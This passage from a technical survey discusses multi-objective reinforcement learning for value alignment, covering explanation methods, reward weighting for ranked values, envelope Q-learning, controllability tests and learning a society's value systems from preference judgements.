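This is the clearest evidence that an explanation of trade-offs improves people's judgement of a whole policy. The study does not show which part of the explanation helped. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, so they could work out the cost of each alternative and reject the robot's plan if they found a cheaper one. A list of alternatives without reasons might have worked as well. People who cannot put a price on intrusiveness would have to compare the options by judgement, and it is not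 known whether they would benefit as much.

#### Showing the action not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) returns to contrasting single decisions. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action once, then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. A video shows the result next to what the agent actually did. COViz selects moments where the two paths end in states of very different value to the agent.

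In their main experiment, 115 people judged the priorities of three simulated drivers. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% |
| COViz | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% |

The combination was significantly better than each of the others. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation, with similar results (40%, 48% and 63%). It seems plausible that the bars give the agent's reasons and the video shows how those reasons affect its driving. Yet 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked COViz first, although participants did worst with it.

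The absolute scores call for some caution, since even the best group was wrong in over a third of cases. Amitai and colleagues describe the results for COViz and for the bars as better than random. Their sample question offers two rewards, so guessing would be right half the time. If participants could also answer "indifferent", as in Septon and colleagues' study, guessing would be right a third of the time.

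COViz is faithful to the deployed policy because that policy produces both paths after the first action. Its weakness is that one unusual action often makes no lasting difference. For example, if a car changes lanes and then changes back, the two videos look almost the same.

### Removing a behaviour to see what it contributes

Reward bars and contrasts start from a decision. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) starts from recurring patterns of movement and tries to measure how much each contributes to each objective. It explains an expert policy, a neural network that receives the weights on the objectives as an input. For a given set of weights, the method has four steps:

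1. Record 25 runs of the expert, with 5% random actions, and cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 time steps.
2. Turn each piece into a list of numbers with the expert's own network, and group similar pieces into clusters.
3. Train a smaller policy to imitate the full set of recordings. Then train further policies in the same way, each without one of the clusters.
4. Compare the returns of these policies on each objective.

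The reasoning resembles an experiment in which a biologist disables one gene at a time. If speed falls when a cluster is missing, the behaviour in that cluster presumably served speed. For HalfCheetah, the running robot, Rajapakse and colleagues found three clusters at equal weights on speed and energy saving:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving | Change in speed | Change in energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
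| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 | | |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | +34% | −15% |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | +24% | −6% |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | −29% | +11% |

In the videos, cluster 0 consists of small, slow hops. This fits the measured results, because a robot trained without slow hops runs faster and uses more energy. The paper's discussion section mistakenly states the opposite, that removing cluster 0 improved energy saving and reduced speed.

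Rajapakse and colleagues rank the clusters by an attribution score, $|w_1 \Delta_1 - w_2 \Delta_2|$, where $\Delta_i$ is the relative loss on objective i and $w_i$ is that objective's weight. The score is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and hurts the other. The published scores use the weights for two of the three robots, but apparently not for HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's cluster 0 has a score of 0.488, which is 0.340 + 0.148. With the weights of one half, it would be 0.244. The most influential cluster for a swimming robot at equal weights has a score of 0.363, so a reader comparing the tables would wrongly rank the HalfCheetah cluster higher.

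The score can also be near zero for behaviour that serves both objectives. A four-legged robot rewarded for moving along two different axes sometimes ran diagonally. Without the cluster of diagonal runs in its training data, the imitating policy lost 14% on one objective and 13% on the other, but the losses nearly cancelled, so the score was only 0.004. Rajapakse and colleagues had to watch the videos to tell whether the cluster was useful or removing it had made the training data too poor.

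A more basic difficulty is that the experiment measures the imitating policies, not the expert. At equal weights, the expert swimmer earned 130 on speed, but its imitator earned only 100. Removing one cluster of the expert's behaviour from the training data raised the imitator's return to 126, closer to the expert's. A change of that size could be due to imperfect imitation as much as to anything the expert does. The tables give a single return for each policy and don't show how much it would vary across repeated training runs.

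The HalfCheetah figures raise a similar doubt. If we take the returns at face value, their equally weighted sum is 1,955 for the policy trained on all the data and 2,100 for the policy trained without cluster 0. If the first policy were optimal for equal weights, removing training data could not have raised this sum. The slow hops may therefore be a flaw in how the imitator balances speed and energy, rather than a behaviour that maintains the balance. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the gap between expert and imitator, and suggest better imitation as future work. They also note the computation needed to train a new policy for each cluster.

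The method's results concern reward components, and a person has to look at each cluster and name it, for example "slow hops". For a delivery robot, clusters like "waits at crossings" or "cuts through the cemetery" could inform a town council, perhaps better than scores would. Rajapakse and colleagues checked the clusters by watching videos themselves, and did not test whether other people would describe the clusters the same way or use them to choose better policies.

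### Interpretability by design

One can also build policies so that their trade-offs are visible from the start. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Wang and Herrmann, 2026) does this using a neural network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Its algorithm, LLE-MORL, trains a policy for one set of weights on the objectives, then briefly retrains it for slightly different weights. The change in the parameters gives a direction, and moving further along it produces new policies without further training.

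For example, suppose a brief retraining moves a policy's returns from (6, 6) to (6.5, 5.6). Doubling the change in the parameters should give returns of about (7, 5.2). With d objectives, d − 1 such directions are enough to explore the nearby part of the Pareto front. The algorithm tests the new policies, discards the dominated ones and trains the others a little more. Xia and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the error stays bounded for a suitable range of steps. The relationship between parameters and returns is only local. Two separately trained policies could have similar returns but very different parameters, and retraining sometimes moved a policy to a different part of the front.

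An operator can use the result to shift the robot's behaviour towards speed or energy saving. The method works on the actual policies rather than on stand-ins, although the final round of training moves them off the straight line. But knowing how to make this shift does not explain why the robot takes a particular step, or which behaviour it gives up for more speed. The objectives are again reward components.

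The experiments with LLE-MORL test the quality of its front. In the longer training runs with the two-objective Hopper, its policies reached a hypervolume of 487,000, against 375,000 for the best competing method. On the two tasks with three objectives, it again had the largest hypervolume, but a competitor did slightly better on average across different weights. "Interpretability" here means a mathematical property of the parameters. Xia and colleagues expect the structure to help people select a policy, but they say this was not their main focus, and the experiments did not involve users, so the benefit to people is still a conjecture.

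*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a Pac-Man agent with two complete policies. One maximises the game score. The other was learned from 100 demonstrations of games in which the player avoids eating ghosts, which stands in for an unwritten social norm. At each step, a third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy acts, so an observer can always see which one is acting.

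At moderate settings, the orchestrator learned to use the norm-following policy while a ghost is edible and the score-maximising policy otherwise. Almost anyone can understand this rule, and it is exactly true of the deployed agent because the switch controls the agent's behaviour. It also comes closer to a value than speed or energy does, since it refers to a norm that the agent learned from examples of acceptable conduct.

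The weight on the norm, a number λ between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off and is harder to interpret. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. This tipping point resembles the delivery robot's corner weights. Someone told that the norm had "only 30% of the weight" would be wrong to expect frequent violations.

Both policies also remain opaque, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, and their labels don't fully describe what they learned. The norm-following policy also learned to value eating dots, winning and staying alive, because the players in the demonstrations did those things too. When it turns left, it may be avoiding a ghost or heading for a dot. The other policy might well have turned left too, in which case the norm made no difference to that step. The display would be more informative if it also showed what the other policy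 would have done.

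## Finding the policy for a stated value system

So far we have mostly started from a policy and looked for the values behind it. A fire brigade writing a protocol has the opposite problem. It knows its values and needs a policy that serves them in the right proportion. It can compute the Pareto front and choose from it, train a single policy that adjusts to any weighting of those values, or set the rewards so that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the right policy.

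### Computing the front, then choosing

Since a protocol is mathematically a policy, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose that organisations design their protocols in four steps:

1. Turn the simulated scenario and the value scores into a MOMDP.
2. Compute the return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies.
3. Let the people responsible for the protocol choose one of these vectors.
4. Work out which policy produces the chosen vector.

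The second step uses Pareto value iteration. For each state, this algorithm keeps a list of the return vectors that the agent can earn from there. To update a list, it adds each action's reward vector to the discounted vectors on the next state's list, then deletes any result that another dominates. It repeats this until the lists stop changing.

In the delivery robot example with two stops, hurrying earns (4, 0), taking care earns (0, 4) and compromising earns (1.5, 1.5). The list for the last stop contains these three vectors. Adding each action's rewards to each vector gives six different totals for the first stop. The algorithm deletes (3, 3), which (4, 4) dominates, and keeps the other five.

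The lists contain vectors but no policies, so the fourth step finds a policy by working backwards from the chosen vector. Suppose the operator chooses (5.5, 1.5). If the robot hurries at the first stop, it still needs (1.5, 1.5), which is on the last stop's list, so it should compromise there. If it took care first, it would need (5.5, −2.5), which is not on the list. Compromising first and then hurrying also produces the chosen vector. People may well care which of these two policies the robot follows if, for example, one of the stops is outside a school.

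In the firefighter scenario, with a discount factor of 0.7, the algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols. To illustrate the choice, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the decision-makers pick the one with the most proximity. Its alignment is 0.48 with professionalism and 0.74 with proximity. They then calculate, for each possible first action, how close its reward plus the best-fitting continuation comes to the chosen vector:

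| First action | Distance from the chosen vector |
|---|---|
| Evacuate an occupant | 0 |
| Suppress aggressively | 0.21 |
| Contain the fire | 0.6 |
| Make the equipment ready | 0.69 |
| Assess and plan | 1.06 |

The protocol therefore starts with a rescue, although the equipment is not ready and visibility is poor. In this version of the scenario, a rescue under those conditions lowers the firefighter's health by one level. When we work through the rules by hand, proximity is highest if the firefighter brings out two people, contains the fire once, brings out the other two and then suppresses the remaining fire. The proximity of this run is 0.74, matching the published value. Everyone gets out, but the firefighter loses two levels of health and would have been incapacitated by losing a third.

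Decision-makers who saw only the pair (0.48, 0.74) would not know this. The Catalan brigade puts its firefighters' safety first, so it would be unlikely to choose this protocol if it knew. No brigade has yet used this method to choose a protocol, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave the study of real organisations to future work.

Osman and colleagues want to use the same calculations to train recruits. A simulator would show recruits which values their decisions favoured and how to bring those decisions closer to the brigade's priorities. It could also show several good ways to handle an incident, each with a different balance of values.

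### One policy that takes weights as an input

Storing a separate policy for every trade-off becomes impractical when the front is large. An alternative is to train a single neural network that takes the current state and the weights as input. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes such a policy for cars that lets passengers change the weights on comfort, speed and other aspects of driving style during use.

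A well-known method for training such networks is envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) introduced in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Envelope Q-learning estimates a whole return vector **Q**(s, a, **w**) for each choice of weights **w**. Its target is

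$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}').$$

The update is unusual because it also searches over **w**′, using what the algorithm has learned for other weights to find the best continuation for the weights **w**. Suppose the robot has discovered Policy C, with returns of (8, 5), while training with a weight of 0.7 on punctuality, but its best estimate for equal weights is still B's (4, 6). An update that used only the estimates for equal weights would keep B, which scores 5. The envelope update also evaluates C, which scores 6.5, and switches to it.

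Yang and colleagues prove that each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error in the weighted sums by at most γ. The weighted sums therefore converge to the best achievable value for every choice of weights. If two policies tie, the estimate may converge to either policy's return vector.

The proof assumes that every round covers all states, actions and weights. In practice, the algorithm trains a network on samples. It can reuse each recorded step for many weights, because the weights don't affect how the world responds to an action. Training first matches the whole return vector, then gradually shifts to matching only the weighted sum.

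Yang and colleagues compared the method with one that updates each choice of weights separately:

| Task | Measure | Separate updates | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree (six nutrients) | Coverage of the best policies, at most 1 | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant booking by dialogue | Average weighted sum | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario (five objectives) | Average weighted sum | 163 | 321 |

On a submarine task similar to those described earlier, the two methods performed almost equally well. Both did worse when the fruit tree grew from 32 to 128 possible outcomes. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on controlling communication networks, criticises envelope Q-learning for making a single agent explore every combination of state, action and weights, so it learns slowly and covers some combinations poorly.

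The tests also suit the method, because every outcome in the fruit tree is best for some weights, and Yang and colleagues made sure that weights can select every Pareto-optimal outcome in the submarine task. Envelope Q-learning will not find Policy B for an operator who wants it, however long it trains, because no weights select that policy.

#### Does the agent follow the weights?

A network that receives weights as an input may still ignore them. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on three games with a standard algorithm, and compared a version that receives weights with versions that don't. In a battle game, an agent without weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, while the agent with weights had only 0.37. The agent without weights also had a higher *expected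 utility*. This is calculated by finding the agent's outcome with the highest weighted sum for each choice of weights, even if the agent produced that outcome in response to different weights, and then averaging those sums.

They therefore gave the agent 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and calculated a rank correlation for each objective. It is 1 if a higher weight always goes with a higher return on that objective, about 0 if there is no connection and −1 if the relationship is reversed:

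| Game | Correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, quick drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Battle game | experience 0.74, deaths 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | deaths 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |

When the weights switched to rotation alone during a game, the Tetris agent soon began to rotate its pieces much more often. But in the battle game, the weight on towers made almost no difference, and in Snake, a higher weight on corpses tended to lower the return on corpses. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward was badly designed.

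A negative correlation between an objective's weight and its return doesn't prove that the agent is choosing badly, though. Consider an agent that can choose only between returns of (8, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 10). With weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0) it should choose the first, and with weights of (0.4, 0, 0.6) it should choose the second. Both choices are optimal, even though the weight on the first objective has risen and its return has fallen from 8 to 0. It is fairer to test the agent by raising one weight while keeping the ratios between the others fixed, because the return on that objective then can't fall if the agent is choosing optimally.

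### Designing the rewards for an ordinary learner

A designer may prefer to change the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for a single moral value in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. In their example, rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw it aside, which may hurt a passer-by, or take longer and carry it to a bin. The designer adds an ethical reward to the agent's own reward and gives the ethical reward enough weight that the best policy is to use the bin.

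Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extend this to several values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They represent a value system as a strict order of values rather than a set of weights. A policy that does better on the first value is always preferable, and later values only break ties. The agent's own goal also counts as a value, called achievement, but it cannot be ranked first. People may be able to say that safety comes before comfort even if they cannot say how many minutes a passenger's comfort is worth.

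They prove that in any finite MOMDP, for any such order, there are positive weights under which every optimal policy is also best according to the order. In the delivery robot example, if safety comes first, the right policy is D, with returns of (0, 10). C gains 8 points of punctuality over D and loses 5 of safety, so if punctuality has a weight of 1, D beats C when the weight on safety is above 8/5 = 1.6. For the other policies, the ratio of punctuality gained to safety lost is at most 1, so D beats them at that weight too. In a finite model, we need to compare only finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state, so there is always a highest ratio to exceed. With three values, we can combine the lower two in this way and then repeat the step to weight the first against that combination.

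The guarantee covers only the optimal policy. With a weight of 2 on safety, D scores 20, C scores 18 and B scores 16. C therefore scores higher than B, although the order would rank B above C because B is safer. A learner that stops just short of the optimum may end up with C instead of B.

To find suitable weights, the method computes the policies that are best for some positive weights, ranks them by the stated order of values and takes the first. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others. It minimizes the weights on the assumption that incentives cost the designer something.

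#### A car with three values

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test the method on a simulated car that has to reach its destination while two pedestrians move around, partly at random. The value system ranks safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car receives a reward of 14 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. It also loses 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy area.

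Fourteen policies were each best for some set of positive weights. The one ranked first avoids every pedestrian and bump, and earns 6 on achievement. A car optimized only for arriving earns 10, so the first-ranked policy takes four more steps. The method gave achievement a weight of 1, comfort 0.75 and safety 0.55, and a simple Q-learning agent then learned the first-ranked policy.

Safety thus has the lowest weight, although it is the most important value, so anyone who read the weights as priorities would get the value system backwards. (This follows the order in which the paper lists the rewards, though one passage seems to swap safety and comfort.) Safety's weight can be low because the penalty of 10 is already large compared with the few steps the car could save.

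For the same reason, the weights are specific to this map. After weighting, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 5.5 points, the same as for 5.5 extra steps. If roadworks made the safe route ten steps longer, a car that learned with these weights would run the pedestrian over. The designer would have to compute new weights for the new map, because reusing the old ones would lose the guarantee.

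A strict order can also make an agent too cautious, just as a very large penalty for lying can keep it from talking to patients. If every trip carries a tiny risk to pedestrians, the top-ranked policy is to stay parked. This doesn't happen in the example because a risk-free route exists.

#### The cost of more values

The method's cost lies almost entirely in its first step. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured this in an artificial grid world with one dimension for each objective. With seven positions per dimension, the average times were:

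| Objectives | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Sorting the policies and finding the weights took about a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives, so an organisation that changes the order of its values can get new weights almost at once. Part of the growth in the table comes from the number of states, which rises sevenfold with each objective, so adding a value in a fixed environment would probably increase the computing time less. Even so, 13 of the 64 configurations took longer than ten hours, and none had more than nine objectives. Representing all ten of Schwartz's values this way would be feasible only in very small worlds.

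A journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same three values for the car and finds that changing their order changes the car's ethical behaviour.

### When people cannot state their priorities

Many people can't state weights or put their values in a strict order, but they can choose between outcomes. Suppose the robot's engineers have computed the convex coverage set, which consists of A, C and D. They ask the operator to choose between C and D. If the operator chooses C, they then ask for a choice between C and A. Two questions are enough to find the best policy for anyone with linear priorities.

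The engineers should also offer B. An operator who prefers B to both C and D cannot have linear priorities, since no weights make B the best of the three. The engineers could then ask whether the operator requires a minimum level of safety. With ten values and dozens of policies, people would have to answer many more questions, and their answers would be less consistent.

If someone can score whole runs, an agent that takes the weights on its objectives as input can search for the weights that earn the highest scores. Yang and colleagues tried this with five versions of Super Mario, each of which rewarded only one objective. After 100 games, the rewarded objective had the highest inferred weight in three of the five versions. In the version that rewarded only defeating enemies, collecting coins got 39% of the weight and defeating enemies got 23%.

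An agent can also adjust during use, like the system that apologises and switches policy when the user seems displeased. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose that such an agent start with a default policy from the front and read the user's facial expression or tone of voice after each run. One version of their update changes the priority of objective i by

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\, \zeta \left(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}\right) - \tau_i,$$

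where ζ is positive for a good reaction and negative for a bad one, $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the change and $\tau_i$ is a threshold.

The difficulty is working out why the user is unhappy. Suppose the robot has scored 8 for punctuality and 5 for safety, the ideal is 10 for each, and the customer frowns, so ζ = −1. With α = 1 and no threshold, the priority of punctuality rises by 2 and the priority of safety by 5. If the customer frowned because the parcel was late, the robot will probably be even later next time. The formula gives the largest increase to whichever objective fell furthest short of its ideal, and which objective that is also depends on the units.

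*Adaptive Alignment* describes a framework and reports no experiments. Harland and colleagues point out that the agent can correct itself only after it has done something unwelcome, and may then need to offer the user an explanation or some form of repair. They also suggest moving to a neighbouring policy on the front instead of a distant one, so that changes seem gradual. But neighbouring policies can behave very differently, as with the robot that switched from the main road to the cemetery.

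### Missing the right policy with a known utility function

Even when the utility function is fully known, a learning algorithm may not find the policy that maximises it. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* demonstrates this with a tiny problem called Space Traders. A spaceship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and chooses one of three ways to travel on each leg:

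| Way of travelling | A to B: success, average time | B to A: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

Under the utility function, the best policy is the fastest one that completes the round trip at least 88% of the time. Of the nine policies that don't randomise, the best is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

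A standard multi-objective version of Q-learning found this policy in only 1 of 20 training runs. In 13 runs it settled on the reverse, flying out indirectly and returning directly, which is equally reliable but takes 19.9. The algorithm chooses each action by looking ahead from the current state. At planet B, a direct return has a 90% chance of success, which meets the requirement, and is faster than an indirect one, so the algorithm picks it without accounting for the ships that never reached B. If the outward flight is also direct, only 81% of round trips succeed, so the ship has to take the slow route out to meet the requirement.

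Chance causes a second problem. The algorithm keeps adjusting its estimates after every trip, so a lucky streak can push an unreliable policy above 88% for a while. Lowering the learning rate step by step to zero calms the estimates. The paper tested this with the standard algorithm and three alternatives, and counted how many of 20 training runs found the right policy:

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
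|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 for a failed trip | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics on all trips, including those that never reach B | 15 | 20 |
| Commitment to a whole policy before departure | 14 | 20 |

The standard algorithm did worse when its estimates fluctuated less, because it then settled on the wrong policy every time. Two of the alternatives that looked like solutions failed when the problem changed slightly. The penalty scored 0 of 20 when the direct route to B gained an intermediate stop, and the method with extra statistics scored 0 of 20 when the travel times changed so that the reverse policy became the best one. Committing to a whole policy avoids the faulty reasoning at planet B, but the algorithm then has to try every policy, which is easy with nine policies and impossible in the firefighter scenario.

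The "right" policy is also right only among policies that don't randomise. A ship that teleports out and returns indirectly on 80% of trips, and flies indirectly both ways on the rest, also succeeds 88% of the time, with an average time of only 11.2. Whoever specifies the utility function should therefore say whether the policy may randomise.

### Testing a claimed match

Imagine that a supplier offers a fire brigade a policy and says that it follows the brigade's value system. The brigade could test the claim as follows:

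1. **Write down the value system before looking at the policy.** This includes the units of each value, the form of the priorities (weights, an order or thresholds), whether they apply to the average or to every run, and whether the policy may randomise.
2. **Measure the returns in new runs.** The learning algorithm's own estimates may be wrong, as in Space Traders. Small differences need a lot of data. For a success rate of 90% to exceed a required 88% by two standard errors, one needs about 900 runs.
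3. **Look for a better policy.** A different algorithm should get the same value system and the same simulator. If it finds a policy with a higher score, the supplier's policy is not the best match. If it doesn't, the claim has survived a test, but this isn't a proof.
4. **Change the priorities.** If the policy takes weights, the brigade can raise one of them and keep the ratios between the others fixed. The return on that value should not fall by more than chance would explain, and it should rise at some point if better returns are possible.
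5. **Change the situation.** A severe fire or a blocked staircase may reveal that the rewards produced the right behaviour only in the original scenario. The supplier should predict what the policy will do before anyone runs the test.
6. **Show firefighters what the policy does.** They should see whole incidents, including bad ones, next to those of policies with similar returns. If they reject a policy that has passed the other tests, the stated value system probably leaves out something they care about, such as the injuries behind a proximity score of 0.74.

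## Learning value systems and policies from people's judgements

A fire brigade can compute a policy for its value system if it can score every action on every value and rank the values. Many people can do neither, but they can say which of two recorded incidents went better. Two papers from 2026 try to learn both the grounding and the weights from such judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues study one agent at a time and also use its observed behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* sorts the members of a society into groups with similar priorities and learns a policy for each group.

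### One agent: first the meanings, then the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the problem into two tasks. They first learn the grounding, one reward function per value, from experts who compare trajectories on each value separately. They then learn the weight an agent gives each value from its behaviour. The method needs a list of named values in advance, and it assumes that everyone understands those values in roughly the same way.

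The experts say how much better one trajectory is than another, as a number y between 0 and 1. If A(τ) is the alignment of trajectory τ with the value, then

$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}.$$

Only the difference between the two alignments affects y. In the earlier route example, the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and the motorway −2.1, so the expert's answer is 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or 0.57. On sustainability the scores are −2.0 and −1.2, so the answer is 0.31. A neural network assigns a reward to every step. The algorithm adds up the rewards along each trajectory and puts the totals into the same formula. Training then adjusts the network until the formula reproduces the experts' answers.

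These numbers carry more information than plain preferences. An answer of 0.57 means that the two totals differ by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.3. If a chain of comparisons links every trajectory to every other, these differences determine all the totals up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect which trajectory is better. When the reward is a weighted sum of p known features of each step, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough in principle, so four would be enough for fuel use, comfort cost and travel time.

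Hardly anyone could give an answer like 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having people rate each trajectory on a scale instead, and using the ratings in place of the alignments in the formula. But the length of the scale matters. The best and worst trajectories differ by 4 on a five-point scale and by 9 on a ten-point scale. If the experts rate safety out of ten and comfort out of five, the learned safety reward will have more than twice the range of the comfort reward, and "equal weights" will favour safety. Using the same scale for every value avoids this problem, but it assumes that going from worst to best is worth the same on each value.

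For the weights, the paper uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes the standard noise model, in which an agent chooses better actions more often. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, computes the noisy policy that fits them, and compares how often this policy and the observed agent take each action in each state. Since the weights only multiply rewards that are already known, the correction to each weight is simple:

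$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta \left( V_i^{\text{agent}} - V_i^{\text{learner}} \right)$$

Here η is a small step size and $V_i$ is the expected total on value i. If the observed firefighter has a higher total for proximity than the learner's current policy, the weight on proximity goes up. The corrections stop once the totals match, even if the learned weights differ from the firefighter's.

### Recovered weights and recovered routes

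Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and drivers. In the firefighter scenario, they trained the rewards on 10,000 quantified comparisons per value. The learned rewards ranked between 98.7% and 99.5% of random pairs of trajectories correctly, depending on how the two values were weighted. Six simulated firefighters had weights on professionalism from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the algorithm recovered all six weights to within about 0.002.

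That accuracy depends a lot on the set-up. The simulated firefighters make exactly the kind of noisy choices that the algorithm assumes. The researchers also calculated the frequency of each firefighter's actions directly from their policy, which is like watching someone handle an unlimited number of fires. A real study would have a few incidents per person and would have to detect small differences. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average professionalism of a run only from 4.26 to 4.89, and lowered proximity from 3.51 to 2.91.

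The Shanghai road task has 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned grounding ranked every test pair correctly, but its network received each segment's fuel use, comfort cost and travel time as inputs, so it only had to learn which input matched which value. The firefighter task was harder because the network had to learn from the state and the action that evacuating people is less professional when the fire is severe.

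The algorithm reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers, apart from ties between equally good routes, but often got their weights wrong. Four of the drivers, including the one discussed earlier, illustrate this:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
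| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

Most of the errors shift weight between sustainability and efficiency, which are correlated. Comfort conflicts with both because the researchers treated faster roads as less comfortable, and its weight was never off by more than 0.08. For the driver in the first row, the inferred weights give the right choice of route every time but the wrong result in one in twenty comparisons between routes, most of which this driver would never take.

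### A society with shared meanings and different priorities

In this approach, the experts who define a value and the agent whose weights we infer may be different people who understand the value differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* instead collects both overall judgements and judgements on each value from the same people, with ties allowed. A driver might judge that the city route is more efficient, but that the motorway is more sustainable and better overall.

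The answers show which trajectory someone prefers, but not by how much. To learn rewards from them, the algorithm uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula is the same as before, except that it uses each trajectory's total reward instead of its alignment, and the result is the probability that someone prefers τ to τ′. The total is either the reward on one value or the weighted sum of the rewards on all of them. Suppose the model currently gives this driver weights of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability. The city route then totals −1.87 and the motorway −1.80, so the model gives the motorway a probability of 52%. The driver chose the motorway, so the penalty for this answer is −ln 0.52, or about 0.66. If the model had given the motorway 90%, the penalty would have been 0.11. Training reduces the average penalty over all the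 answers.

Minimising the penalty alone would push the totals ever further apart, because raising the predicted probability from 90% to 99% reduces the penalty again. The implementation therefore aims for 90% on every clear preference, which corresponds to a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the totals. This target is the same whether the choice was easy or agonising, so any information about how much better one option is than another has to come from fitting many comparisons at once.

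In the model of a society, everyone shares one reward vector, and each of several groups has its own weights. Giving every person their own weights would fit the answers more closely, but a council can discuss four sets of priorities more easily than a thousand. According to the paper, such groups are likely because people in the same part of a society share a culture.

Sharing the rewards also makes it possible to compare groups' weights. Plain preferences do not fix the units of a value, so "this group gives efficiency 55% of the weight" means little by itself. But a change of units affects all groups in the same way, so "this group cares more about efficiency, relative to sustainability, than that one" remains true.

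### Measuring how well the model fits

Three of the paper's measures use *discordance*, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently.

*Coherence* measures how well the learned rewards capture what people mean by a value. To compute it, we measure the discordance between the learned ranking on that value and each person's answers about it, average this over all people, and subtract the result from 1.

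*Representativeness* is the same calculation for the overall answers. It compares each person's answers with the ranking that their group's weights produce.

*Conciseness* is the discordance between the two groups whose rankings are most alike, so it is low when two groups are nearly duplicates.

Suppose three residents each judge 20 pairs, and their groups' weights contradict one, two and three of their answers respectively. The discordances are 5%, 10% and 15%, so representativeness is 0.9. If the two groups order six of the 20 pairs differently, conciseness is 0.3. Suppose splitting one group in two raises representativeness to 0.95, but the two new groups order only one pair differently. Conciseness then falls to 0.05.

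Whether to accept the split depends on how we trade these measures off. A standard index by Ray and Turi divides 1 minus representativeness by conciseness, and lower is better. It goes from 0.33 to 1, which counts against the split. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

This falls from 0.077 to 0.048, so the split is an improvement. The change avoids dividing by numbers close to zero and deliberately puts representativeness first. But because the denominator lies between 1 and 2, near-duplicate groups are penalized very little.

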